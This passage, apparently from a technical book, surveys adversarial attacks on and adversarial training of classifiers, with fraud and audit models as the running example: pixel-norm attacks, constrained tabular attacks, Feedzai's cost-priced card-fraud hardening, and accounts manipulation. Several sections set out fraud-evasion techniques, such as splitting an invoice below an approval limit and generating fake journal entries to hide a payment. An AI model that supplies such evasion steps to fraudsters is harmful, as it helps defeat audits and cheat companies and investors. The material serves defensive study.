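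Auditors must keep clients' records confidential, but an audit firm may want to train one model on many clients' ledgers and use it at all of them. The attack lets someone test whether a record they already have was in the training data, but it doesn't extract unknown records. A supplier has its own invoices, so if it could query the model, it might learn that one of them was in a training set of suspected frauds, and that it was therefore under suspicion. Similarly, an employee of one client who had seen a competitor's invoice might confirm that the competitor was also a client.

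Song and colleagues didn't test accounting models, so the size of the risk there is unknown. A firm can avoid sharing data between clients by training a separate model for each, although each model then has fewer examples to learn from. If it does pool records, it should hide the model's exact scores and limit who can query it. Before using the model at another client, the firm can also test it with a membership inference attack, using records from the training data and similar ones that were not in it.

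## Manipulations the training did not cover

A model that resists one kind of change may barely resist another. The digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained resists changes of up to 0.3 to every pixel, but its accuracy falls sharply just beyond that limit. Large changes to only a few pixels can also fool it easily.

### Large changes to a few pixels

The thresholds in the network's first layer cancel small changes to black pixels, however many pixels the manipulator changes. But a single black pixel raised to 1 passes the thresholds and produces the same output as a real white pixel.

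The change that fools the model is smaller by other measures, such as ℓ2 size. Turning four black pixels white has an ℓ2 size of 2, compared with 8.4 for moving all 784 pixels by 0.3.

Mądry and colleagues had reported that their network also resisted ℓ2 changes, with quite good accuracy even at a size of 4.5. They had tested this with PGD, which gets no useful gradient from pixels below a threshold. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, repeated the test with many attacks, including some that use only the network's final answers. Under an ℓ2 version of PGD, the median change needed to fool the network was 4.8. Under the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified picture and moves it towards the original, the median was 1.4. These are their combined results for all attacks:

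| Measure and limit | Median change needed, ordinary network | Median change needed, Mądry network | Accuracy at the limit, ordinary | Accuracy at the limit, Mądry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0% | 88% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 8% | 35% |
| Number of pixels, 12 | 9 | 4 | 19% | 0% |

Adversarial training helped a lot against the changes it covered and a little against ℓ2 changes, but it made the network easier to fool by changing a few pixels. Schott and colleagues also tested a network that had no adversarial training but rounded every pixel to black or white. It classified 64 percent of images correctly at the ℓ∞ limit, so much of the Madry network's resistance probably came from a shortcut that works for black-and-white digits.

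A manipulator can exploit this without access to the network. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) altered digits to fool three ordinary networks, then tried them on the Mądry network. Their attack keeps a mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 sizes of the change small and sets no limit on any single pixel. One version fooled the Mądry network on 94.5 percent of 1,000 digits, with an average ℓ2 size of 4.2. PGD fooled it on 99.9 percent, but only with an ε of 0.8 and almost eight times as much total change. Sharma and Chen judged their digits less distorted than PGD's, but they did so by eye, without a panel of raters.

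Training with a larger ε did not help. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network at an ε of 0.4 or more, its accuracy fell to about 11 percent, which a network can score by answering "1" every time. They concluded that 0.3 was the largest ε it could be trained to resist. That limit applies only to this training method, because another model, described earlier, provably kept its answers on most digits at 0.4. But an ε large enough to let a black pixel turn white would also let the manipulator erase the digit, so no single ℓ∞ limit can cover large changes to a few pixels and still ensure that the digit is recognizable.

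### Rotations, shifts and unseen attacks

A slight rotation changes many of a picture's pixels by large amounts, although people hardly notice it. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. They tried 775 combinations on each picture and counted the network as wrong if it misclassified any of the resulting versions. The accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 99 to 26 percent on digits, from 93 to 3 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 76 to 31 percent on ImageNet.

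Gradient attacks worked much less well than trying every combination of angle and position. The loss has many misleading peaks as these vary, unlike the tightly clustered maxima that Mądry and colleagues found for small pixel changes. Gradient attacks could also work poorly on a field with a short list of options, such as the account an employee posts to, but a tester can try every option.

Resistance to small pixel changes carries over poorly to rotations. CIFAR-10 results in Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) imply about 9 percent accuracy under rotations and shifts for an ℓ∞-trained network, against 5.9 percent for an ordinary one. Training on rotations works better. Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random rotations and shifts of each training picture and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long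 as ordinary training. They also combined a network's predictions on several random versions of each test picture by vote. Their best ImageNet network got 56 percent right under the strongest attack, compared with 34 percent for a network trained on random rotations and shifts.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested networks on attacks that played no part in their training. Six of these made up the main test: ℓ1 changes, warping, changes to a compressed version of the picture, and simulated fog, snow and textured noise. The researchers divided each network's accuracy, summed over six sizes of change, by the best that networks trained at various strengths on that same attack had achieved. A score of 50 therefore means half the accuracy of the specialists. For networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes with ℓ∞ changes, the results were:

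| Training ε, in steps of 1/255 | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score on the six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Kang and colleagues describe this as little robustness to unforeseen attacks, which seems too harsh for a score that tripled from 14 to 42. Their more useful finding is that stronger training helped against unseen attacks only up to a point. Raising ε from 4 to 16 lowered the score on those attacks even though it improved the score on the attack used in training, so a developer who tested only with ℓ∞ changes would have chosen the network that did worse on unseen attacks. Training on ℓ2 changes did better, with a best average score of 50.7 on the unseen attacks and 76.8 percent accuracy on clean inputs.

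### Training on several sets at once

If a manipulator can use any of several methods, the perturbation set is the union of the methods' individual sets. Tramèr and Boneh attack each training example once for each individual set. Their "max" strategy then trains only on the version with the highest loss, while their "avg" strategy trains on all the versions with equal weight.

The linear fraud model has weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and gives the fraudulent entry a logit of 0.5. A manipulator could either change every feature by up to 0.12 or make changes that add up to 0.3. The first method lowers the logit to 0.08, so the model still flags the entry, with a loss of 0.654. The second puts the whole 0.3 on the first feature and lowers the logit to −0.1, so the model misses the entry, with a loss of 0.744. The max strategy trains only on the second version, which has the higher loss, while the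 average strategy trains on both, for a mean loss of 0.699.

Sometimes no model can resist both methods. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one reliable feature and many weak ones. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, a manipulator with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.06 can take an input of class +1 and make its weak features indicate −1, while the reliable feature still indicates +1. A manipulator with an ℓ1 limit of 2 can take an input of class −1 and change its reliable feature from −1 to +1, while the weak features still indicate −1. The two altered inputs look alike but belong to different classes, so every model is wrong at least half the time, averaged over both manipulations. That is no better than a model that always gives the same answer.

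On photos the conflict is milder. In Tramèr and Boneh's tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained only on ℓ∞ changes scored 71.0 percent against them, and one trained only on ℓ1 changes scored 66.2 percent against those. A single network that matched both scores would get at most 66.2 percent against a manipulator who picks the better method for each photo. Training on both sets reached 61.1 percent with the max strategy and 59.4 percent with the average strategy. Against the same manipulator, the network trained only on ℓ∞ changes scored 16.4 percent, but the one trained only on ℓ1 changes scored 53.1 percent, so training on ℓ1 changes alone gave most of the protection.

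Digits were harder, because networks trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes together learned thresholds again. The thresholds protected against the ℓ∞ changes but hid the gradients that the other two attacks needed. The training loss fell, but accuracy was only 52 percent once the researchers added attacks that don't use gradients. A developer who trains on several sets of changes therefore has even more reason to include the gradient-free attack in the final test.

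Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed a third method in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) builds one adversarial example instead of three. At every step, it tries an ℓ∞ step, an ℓ2 step and an ℓ1 step from the current point, brings each result back within its own limit, and keeps the one with the highest loss. They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03, 0.5 and 12:

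| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Best attack for each photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD scored 2.7 points lower than the ℓ∞ specialist against ℓ∞ changes, but 37 points higher against ℓ1 changes. The average strategy had the highest clean accuracy of the three combined methods, but its weakest result was lower than MSD's. It beat the max strategy here but lost to it on digits, 34.9 to 42.1 percent, so a developer can't know in advance which of the two will work better. MSD scored 58.4 percent on digits and was easier to tune. All three methods need roughly one attack's worth of computation per set, so covering three sets triples the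 computation needed for attacks.

Training against each method separately may still leave a network vulnerable to combinations. Tramèr and Boneh let a manipulator divide the allowance between a rotation and small pixel changes. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with the max strategy on both methods fell from 65.7 to 56.0 percent, and that of a digit network fell from 83.8 to 62.6 percent. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1 to 58.0 percent. They proved that, for a linear model, such a mixture is never stronger than the better of the two methods alone.

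Recent work has improved the results without removing the conflict. *S2O* (2026) takes an existing method for training against several sets of changes and adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights. It reports the best combined accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, for two choices of limits on their size. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks. Its researchers briefly trained a network against one type of attack at a time and measured how the network's resistance to each type changed. Overall, the losses outweighed the gains. Training on ℓp changes improved resistance to most of the other kinds, such as natural-looking image corruption, but training on most of those kinds reduced resistance to ℓp changes.

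It is also unclear how far the weakness of ℓ∞-trained networks depends on large changes to a few pixels. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) caps the change to any single pixel and checks whether an ℓ1 attack keeps at least 95 percent of its strength. Against ℓ∞-trained networks, an ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD kept that much strength only with no cap, while Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1 attack kept it with a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A rule that blocks large changes to single features would therefore stop some of these attacks but not others.

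### When the manipulator adapts

The experiments so far fix the attacks in advance, but a real manipulator can switch methods after seeing what gets through. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts.

The CIFAR-10 results of Maini and colleagues show how much accuracy a defender can lose this way. Suppose the defender starts with the ℓ∞-trained network, which gets 50.7 percent right against small changes everywhere. Manipulators switch to ℓ1 changes, and accuracy drops to 16.0 percent. The defender replaces the network with the ℓ2-trained one, which gets 46.6 percent right against ℓ1 changes. Manipulators then go back to small changes everywhere, and accuracy drops to 28.3 percent. The MSD network would have kept 47.0 percent throughout, even if the manipulators had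 picked the most effective method for each photo. When manipulators move second, the defender should compare models by their weakest result rather than by their resistance to the latest attack.

Regular retraining can block a manipulation the defender knows about and force the manipulator to search for another. This has some value if every failed attempt risks exposure. But retraining more often doesn't help against a manipulation nobody has noticed. If auditors take six months to discover a new one and the developer takes another month to retrain against it, it works for seven months, whether the developer normally retrains yearly or weekly.

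Retraining only on the newest attack can also make a model vulnerable again to older ones, as the tests with 21 attacks suggest, so the developer should keep earlier attacks in the training mix. The new protection may also be much weaker than it looks. When Maini and colleagues trained a network on ℓ1 changes made by PGD, it resisted that attack reasonably well but classified only 7.9 percent of inputs correctly against a wider range of ℓ1 attacks.

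### Signs of changes outside the set

Measuring the size of a manipulation requires the original record as well as the altered one. Auditors investigating a confirmed fraud sometimes recover the original, for instance from a delivery note or an earlier draft of the invoice. The developer can then compare the change in each feature with the limit used in training. A single confirmed case outside these limits shows that the set of manipulations covered by the training is too small.

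Even without the originals, auditors can use missed cases to detect manipulations that the final test did not account for. Suppose the test found that an attacker with full knowledge of the model could hide 45 percent of frauds while staying within the limits. Tip-offs and random checks then uncover ten disguised frauds, nine of which the model had passed. If the true rate were 45 percent, nine or more misses out of ten would happen only about once in 220 times. The manipulators are probably either making changes outside the limits or using a better attack within them than the tester did. This inference holds only if the cases were found independently of the model.

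A developer can also check for manipulations the training missed before any fraud comes to light. Kang and colleagues advise keeping some attacks for testing only. If each retrained version of an audit model does better on the attacks used in training but worse on the reserved ones, the training is becoming too narrow. A sudden rise in unusual values in one field, or in records that score just below the threshold, is weaker evidence of a missed manipulation, because a new product or supplier could cause either.

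### Poisoned training data

Adversarial training on inputs does not address poisoned training data, and it can make the poisoning more effective. If a supplier's false invoices are labelled genuine in the training data, and the developer includes records labelled genuine in the adversarial training, the model learns to pass those invoices and everything within ε of them.

Regular retraining can cause this problem. Any fraud that the current model misses may enter the next training set labelled as genuine, so next year's model can learn to accept a trick that worked this year. The developer has to deal with this separately, for example by having auditors check a random sample of the records labelled genuine before each retraining.

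## Hardening models that check payments and accounts

Almost every experiment so far used pictures. A manipulator can change any pixel to any value between black and white, and no rule ties one pixel's value to the others. In payments and accounting entries, some values aren't allowed, and some fields depend on others. A developer who uses the same method as for pictures may train a model against records that could never exist and miss some that could.

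### What changes when the input is a record

In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues sort the limits on a manipulated record into four kinds. The manipulator can't change some fields, such as a credit bureau's record of past loans. Every field has a minimum and a maximum value. Every field also has a type, so a count of items must be a whole number and a currency must come from a fixed list. Finally, some rules link fields, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

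PGD handles categories such as card type poorly. A model usually receives a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, a format called one-hot encoding. Visa might be (1, 0) and Mastercard (0, 1). With an ε of 0.1, PGD can turn Visa into (0.9, 0.1), which describes no card. It can't turn Visa into Mastercard, although a fraudster with a second stolen card can easily make that change.

Many of a model's inputs are also calculated from other records. A card-fraud model, for example, may use the number of payments made with a card in the last 24 hours. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, consider an attack that raises this count directly from 5 to 12. To produce that count, a fraudster would have to move several other payments into the 24-hour window, which would change other calculated inputs too. A more realistic simulation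 would alter the fields that the fraudster controls and then recalculate everything that depends on them.

### Putting a price on each manipulation

Melo and colleagues built a system of this kind at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. Instead of limiting every change by the same ε, they interviewed experts on card fraud and gave each manipulation a cost. Making every change at its maximum costs 100:

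| Manipulation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hide the network connection | 3 |
| Fake the location | 4 |
| Move the payment in time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Change the amount | up to 26 |
| Use a new card number, keeping the other card details | 33 |
| Use a completely different card | 49 |

The fraudster's budget limits how much they can manipulate the input, as ε does. A budget of 30 is enough to change the amount and fake the location, but not to replace the card. With 65, the fraudster can use a different card, hide the connection, fake the location and still change the amount a little.

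The amount can range from 2 percent of the original to five times it, and the cost grows with the logarithm of that ratio. As printed, the formula assigns the same cost to halving a payment as to doubling it. That seems wrong, because Melo and colleagues point out that a smaller payment always reduces the fraudster's profit, while a larger one brings in extra money.

They call their values illustrative, and the developer of an audit model would need different ones. Rewording the description on a false invoice costs the supplier almost nothing. To change the bank account, the supplier has to open a new one, and reducing the amount by $1,000 means receiving $1,000 less.

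### Feedzai's training loop

Feedzai's model is made of boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the amount is above $500, and outputs a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, each correcting some of the remaining errors, and the model adds up their numbers to get a score. Boosted trees are still among the best models for tables of data. Since they have no useful gradient for PGD to follow, the attacker has to try changes and look at the resulting scores.

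The system works as follows:

1. Train a model on unaltered payments.
2. Pick some of the fraudulent payments in the training data. Leave the genuine ones alone.
3. For each fraud, try a range of values for every raw field and keep the single change that lowers the fraud score most. Repeat within the budget until no change helps.
4. Carry each change into the calculated features, so that the score reflects the whole altered record.
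5. Replace the original frauds with the altered ones, still labelled as fraud, and add more trees to the model.
6. Attack every fraud in the validation data and measure how well the model does. Go back to step 2 unless it has stopped improving.

Some of the calculations in step 4 are simple. If a card has spent $1,200 in the last hour, including the current payment of $100, cutting this payment to $50 brings the total to $1,150. Changing a payment's time is harder, because different payments then fall within the hour. Recalculating everything inside the training loop would be slow, so Melo and colleagues estimate the result. For a busy merchant, they look up the average value of the feature at the new time. For features based on only a few payments, they train a separate model on examples where they moved a payment by between one minute and one week and calculated the features exactly. They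 dropped the features they couldn't estimate well, and the fraud model was not significantly worse without them.

### What Feedzai's model gained and lost

The experiment used about 34 million payments made without a physical card, mostly online, of which 1.2 percent were fraudulent. Melo and colleagues trained their models on ten weeks of data, validated them on the next four and tested them on the following six. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of genuine payments, the ordinary model caught 58 percent of frauds. The sample included every card with a fraud but only 5 percent of the other cards, so in real use there would be many more false alarms for each fraud caught.

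Their main measure is the average detection rate as the false-alarm rate goes from 0 to 1 percent. The ordinary model scored 0.42, and random guessing would score 0.005. Under moderately large attacks the ordinary model lost about 30 percent of its score, and under the most aggressive ones it did no better than guessing. The hardened models did much better under attack, but scored 4 to 7 percent lower on unmanipulated payments, which would reduce a score of 0.42 to between 0.39 and 0.40. The loss was greatest for the models trained on the most aggressive attacks.

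As in the earlier break-even example, whether the protection is worth its drawbacks depends on how many frauds involve manipulated inputs. The drawbacks look small for card fraud, where criminals constantly test what gets through.

Two findings could help other developers. First, altering 5 percent of the training frauds was enough to make the model robust. Larger shares made it robust sooner, but it ended up no more robust, or only slightly, and was less accurate on clean payments. Second, the kinds of manipulation in the training attacks mattered more than the exact budget. Models trained with budgets of 65 and 82 were about equally robust, since both budgets allow a change of card. A model trained with a budget of 30, which doesn't allow one, did better than either against small manipulations.

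Melo and colleagues' evidence comes from one private data set and simulated fraudsters. The test attacks also assumed the same costs as in training, so the results don't show what happens if real fraudsters face different ones. As a better test, Melo and colleagues suggest training a hardened model on data from before a known change in fraudsters' behaviour, then testing it on data from after the change.

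### Attacks that obey the rules

Neural networks that read records do have gradients, but an attack that follows them can easily break the rules. Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys it. For the rule about a borrower's accounts, it is

penalty = max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

A record with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total gets a penalty of 2. The gradient attacks search for a record with a high loss and low penalties without changing the locked fields, and they round values that must be whole numbers.

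The complete attack, Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), starts with two versions of PGD adapted in this way. If neither fools the model on a record, CAA runs a slower genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates and needs only the model's outputs. An altered record that breaks any rule counts as a failed attack.

The slower search is well worth including. In a test on loan applications, an ordinary network correctly identified 70.6 percent of the bad loans. It still identified 47.7 percent under the stronger of the two gradient attacks, but only 15.0 percent under the genetic search and 13.5 percent under the full CAA. Testing with gradient attacks alone would have made the network look more than three times as robust as it was.

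Simonetto and colleagues adversarially trained a network of the same design with ordinary PGD, which ignores the rules. The trained network identified 74.5 percent of the bad loans without manipulation and 70.8 percent under CAA. They conclude that such training is sufficient against attackers with full access to the model. This helps developers, because attacks that ignore the rules take much less computation. However, the study covered only loans, phishing links and network traffic from hijacked computers.

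They set out ten kinds of attacker, from the strongest, who has the model, its training data and knowledge of the rules, to the weakest, who has only similar data, perhaps from another bank, and doesn't know the rules. When attackers had to work through a substitute model, TabTransformer was the most robust design among the hardened loan models and VIME the least. No design was reliably the best substitute. Allowing attackers more queries to the loan models made little difference.

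### Two hundred models in TabularBench

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) extended the tests to four data sets and five network designs. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Tabular Bench*, then used CAA to compare more than 200 models on five tasks: the earlier three, detecting malicious software, and predicting which intensive-care patients survive. These are the loan results for networks trained without synthetic data:

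| Network design | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: under CAA | Hardened: clean | Hardened: under CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ordinary networks perform almost equally well on clean records, but their accuracy under attack ranges from zero to 53.6 percent. Adversarial training made two designs much more robust, helped VIME a little, and made STG and TabNet much worse. Simonetto and colleagues write that it improved accuracy under attack in all cases, but their figures for STG and TabNet contradict this.

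The percentages evidently cover only the class that matters, here the bad loans. The hardened TabNet therefore missed every bad loan even in unaltered data, probably because it approved nearly every application. Mądry and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in small digit-recognition networks, which gave the same answer for every picture. The opposite failure would produce high scores. On phishing links, the hardened TabNet scored 99.5 percent on clean data and 91.8 percent under attack, but a network could also reach those figures by calling almost every link malicious. An audit model that did this would flag nearly the whole ledger, so a developer has to check the false alarms before believing a high robust score.

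Adding synthetic records to the training data often helped, but no method of generating them was best for every design. The simplest method, which combines half the fields of one real record with half the fields of another from the same class, came first in 7 of 20 comparisons. Combining journal entries this way would be risky because the new entry's debits and credits might not match.

### A weak result from a financial study

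Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, reports that adversarial training recovered a substantial part of what attacks cost a credit-risk model. The numbers don't support this. They use AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one:

| Model | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.735 | 0.658 |
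| Hardened | 0.743 | 0.666 |

The attack lowered the model's score by 0.077 with or without adversarial training. The training made the model slightly better overall, but no more resistant to manipulation. But it made the predicted probabilities more accurate under attack, cutting the average error from about 8 percentage points to 3. The study shouldn't count for much either way, because it is by one independent researcher, doesn't name its data set, and has a reference with a placeholder where the paper's number should be.

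### How the rules of a test change its result

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, attacked the same models under different rules. One of their data sets contains loans, in which the monthly instalment must fit the other fields:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

Here r is the monthly interest rate and t is the number of months. A loan of $10,000 at 1 percent a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,000, it must also lower the instalment to $298.93, or a simple check will reject the record.

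A tester can let the attack ignore such rules and throw away the invalid records at the end, or make the attack repair the record after every step. The tester can also lock the fields that a manipulator couldn't change. The table gives the number of valid records on which the attack changed a neural network's answer, averaged over three runs:

| Data | Invalid records thrown away at the end | Repaired after every step | Repaired, with fields locked |
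|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The attack could change the loan model's output on roughly one loan in ten, but a tester who only threw away invalid records would have concluded that the model was almost impossible to fool.

Locking fields led to more successful attacks on loans. The attack changed about 2,830 of the model's answers with or without the locks, but without them only 73 percent of those records obeyed every rule. Borrowers evidently don't need the locked fields to change the model's answer, because it relies heavily on information they report themselves, such as income and loan purpose. On online payments, most of the useful information was in fields that a fraudster can't change, and locking them stopped nearly every attack. An audit model would benefit in the same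 way from relying on the date when the bank moved the money instead of the date that an employee typed.

The rules can also change which type of model looks best. Zeng and colleagues compare models using PR-AUC, which summarises what share of flagged records are really bad at each detection rate. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the share of bad records in the data. On online payments, a neural network scored 0.109 under Square Attack and boosted trees scored 0.037. Once invalid records no longer counted, the trees scored 0.548 and the network 0.432. The network had scored 0.433 on clean payments, so removing the invalid records had removed almost all of the attack. The new ranking of the models is therefore close to a ranking on clean data, and a developer can't use it to judge which model would resist valid manipulations.

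For the comparison of defences on these three data sets, Zeng and colleagues repaired every record and locked the fields. These are the PR-AUC scores under attack:

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Combining three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

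Adversarial training did best on all three data sets and helped most on loans, where the manipulator controls the important fields. The hardened loan model scored 0.308 under attack, slightly higher than the undefended model scored on clean loans. The attack relies on gradients, so someone should rule out gradient masking before trusting that figure. Adversarial training didn't help on a fourth data set, of real card payments, but the sampling left only about ten frauds in each test, too few to draw a conclusion.

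*FraudBench* compares defences under only one set of rules per data set, so it can't show whether different rules would change their ranking. TabularBench gives some evidence that they would. There, Simonetto and colleagues found that testing with attacks that ignore the rules overstates robustness and can lead developers to choose a worse defence.

Boosted trees remain harder to test than networks. On the real card payments, they scored 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's final decisions. HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, so the two scores are comparable only if both attacks had the same limit on the size of the change. Still, the gap is large enough that a high score under Square Attack doesn't show that a tree model is robust.

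Even the best of these tests are simplified. Zeng and colleagues limit the size of changes instead of pricing them as Feedzai did. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, similarly finds that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks rather than under real operating conditions.

### Manipulating a company's whole accounts

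Managers who want to mislead investors can manipulate the company's accounts. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff and Benaroch (2025) studied companies that want to report higher earnings while getting a lower score from a fraud model. Existing attacks fail because these two aims conflict. One step might raise earnings but make the accounts look more suspicious, and the next might make them look less suspicious but lower earnings again.

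Raff and Benaroch's attack looks for manipulations that inflate a company's earnings and also lower its fraud score. As it searches, it shifts direction toward whichever aim is furthest from being met. It found 20 times as many manipulations that satisfied both aims as standard attacks did. In about half of cases, a company could inflate its earnings by 100 to 200 percent while reducing its fraud score by 15 percent. Raff and Benaroch worked with lawyers and accountants to keep the manipulations close to real frauds.

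A 15 percent reduction would lower a score from 0.60 to 0.51, which gets the company past the model only if the threshold is between the two. But a company that inflates its earnings by 100 percent has invented half of what it reports. A useful model should give it a much higher score, so even an unchanged score would be a failure. *The Future of AI-Enhanced Fraud* (2026), an article from New Jersey's society of accountants (NJCPA), calls the study a "wake-up call for our profession".

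### Fabricated journal entries

An employee can also hide a fraud by adding entries around it. Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting*, describe how. The employee exports the company's journal entries and trains a neural network to generate more like them. The network, an adversarial autoencoder, places each entry on a two-dimensional map and can turn any point on the map back into an entry. (It is "adversarial" because it trains against a second network, which has nothing to do with adversarial training.)

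Schreyer and colleagues trained one on 307,457 lines from one year of a real company's accounts. The map had 25 clusters, each matching a business process such as incoming supplier invoices or automated payments. Moving within a cluster changed details such as the amount or the supplier. The second network estimates how typical each point is, so an employee can choose a point that gives the desired amount and account and still looks like normal business.

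They give two examples. In the first, an invoice for $47,632.45 is over the company's $25,000 approval limit. The employee replaces it with five generated entries that add up to the same total, the largest for $19,052.98, so a rule that flags invoices above the limit misses them. In the second, a payment of $8,920 went to an account the company rarely uses. The employee leaves that entry unchanged and adds 15 similar payments to the same account, so that it no longer stands out.

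The study shows that a network can generate such entries, but doesn't measure how often auditors' tools would miss them. A nearest-neighbour detector would probably miss the $8,920 payment for much the same reason it would miss a strange entry posted six times.

Training on small changes to single rows doesn't prepare a model for this. The payment of $8,920 hasn't changed, so even an ε of zero covers it, but the rows around it make it look less suspicious. If the auditor fits the detector to the same ledger, the extra entries also poison its training data. The training doesn't cover the split invoice either, because no change to one row can turn it into five.

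A developer could widen the set of manipulations to include splitting and adding entries, and give the model features that cover several rows. For instance, the total invoiced by one supplier in a week would still be $47,632.45 after the split. The employee could respond by spreading the entries over more weeks or more suppliers, but each step would take time or require another false identity. None of these studies tested this kind of adversarial training on journal entries.

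### What auditors can still do

Training can't help a model flag something that isn't in its data, such as an entry that an employee deleted before handing over the ledger or a debt that the company never recorded. Auditors have to look for evidence of these omissions outside that data.

Reconciliation compares the entries with other records. Schreyer and colleagues note that auditors usually check the data they receive against published information, such as the company's annual report. If someone has deleted entries from the auditor's copy without replacing them, the totals won't match. But the five entries that replace the large invoice add up to the same amount, so they would pass this check. The check would also miss a debt that the company left out of both its ledger and its report. Comparing individual payments with bank statements works better against fabricated entries, because the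 employee would have to send real money to make the 15 extra payments appear on the statements.

With outside confirmation, the auditor writes directly to a bank, customer or supplier and asks what it has on record. A supplier can reveal a debt that the company never entered, but only if the auditor asks. An auditor who picks suppliers only from this year's ledger could miss the one owed that debt, so it helps to include suppliers from earlier years. Confirmation fails if the other party is part of the fraud, or if an employee supplied a false address for it.

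Auditors can also check a random sample of the entries that the model didn't flag. A manipulator can't avoid this by making an entry look normal, because its appearance has no effect on the chance that the auditor picks it. The difficulty is that fraud is rare. If 0.1 percent of the unflagged entries are fraudulent, the chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one is

1 − 0.999^300 = 0.26

or 26 percent. Getting to 95 percent would take about 3,000 checks. A clean sample of 300 therefore says little about rare fraud, although it would be strong evidence against a rate of 1 percent or more, which the sample would detect 95 percent of the time.

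Fabricated entries make the manipulator easier to catch in this way, because each gives the auditor another false entry to pick. If the employee splits every fraud into five entries, the chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one rises from 26 to 78 percent. With 15 extra entries around each fraud, it is 99 percent. The auditor then has to recognise the false entry by comparing it with an invoice, a delivery record or a bank statement, because the employee designed the entry to look normal.

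## Hardening models that read text

Some audit models read contracts, invoices, company filings, or reports written by other AI systems. To manipulate these inputs, a supplier might reword the description on a false invoice, or a manager might phrase a risky clause so that it looks standard.

### Why PGD doesn't carry over

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. PGD can change those numbers slightly, but the result usually isn't the embedding of any token, so no text would produce it. PGD had the same problem with card types, but there were only two of those, and a vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens. A manipulator who can choose ten tokens freely has 50,000^10, or about 10^47, combinations to try.

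It is also hard to set a size limit that keeps the right answer the same. "The supplier is not liable for delays" and "The supplier is liable for delays" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. "Fee for advice given in March" and "Consulting services, first quarter, final month" have no words in common but could describe the same work. A limit of one changed word would allow the first change and forbid the second.

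### Searching for harmful word changes

A developer can keep the min-max objective and replace the range of numerical changes with a set of allowed rewrites, R(x):

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in R(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

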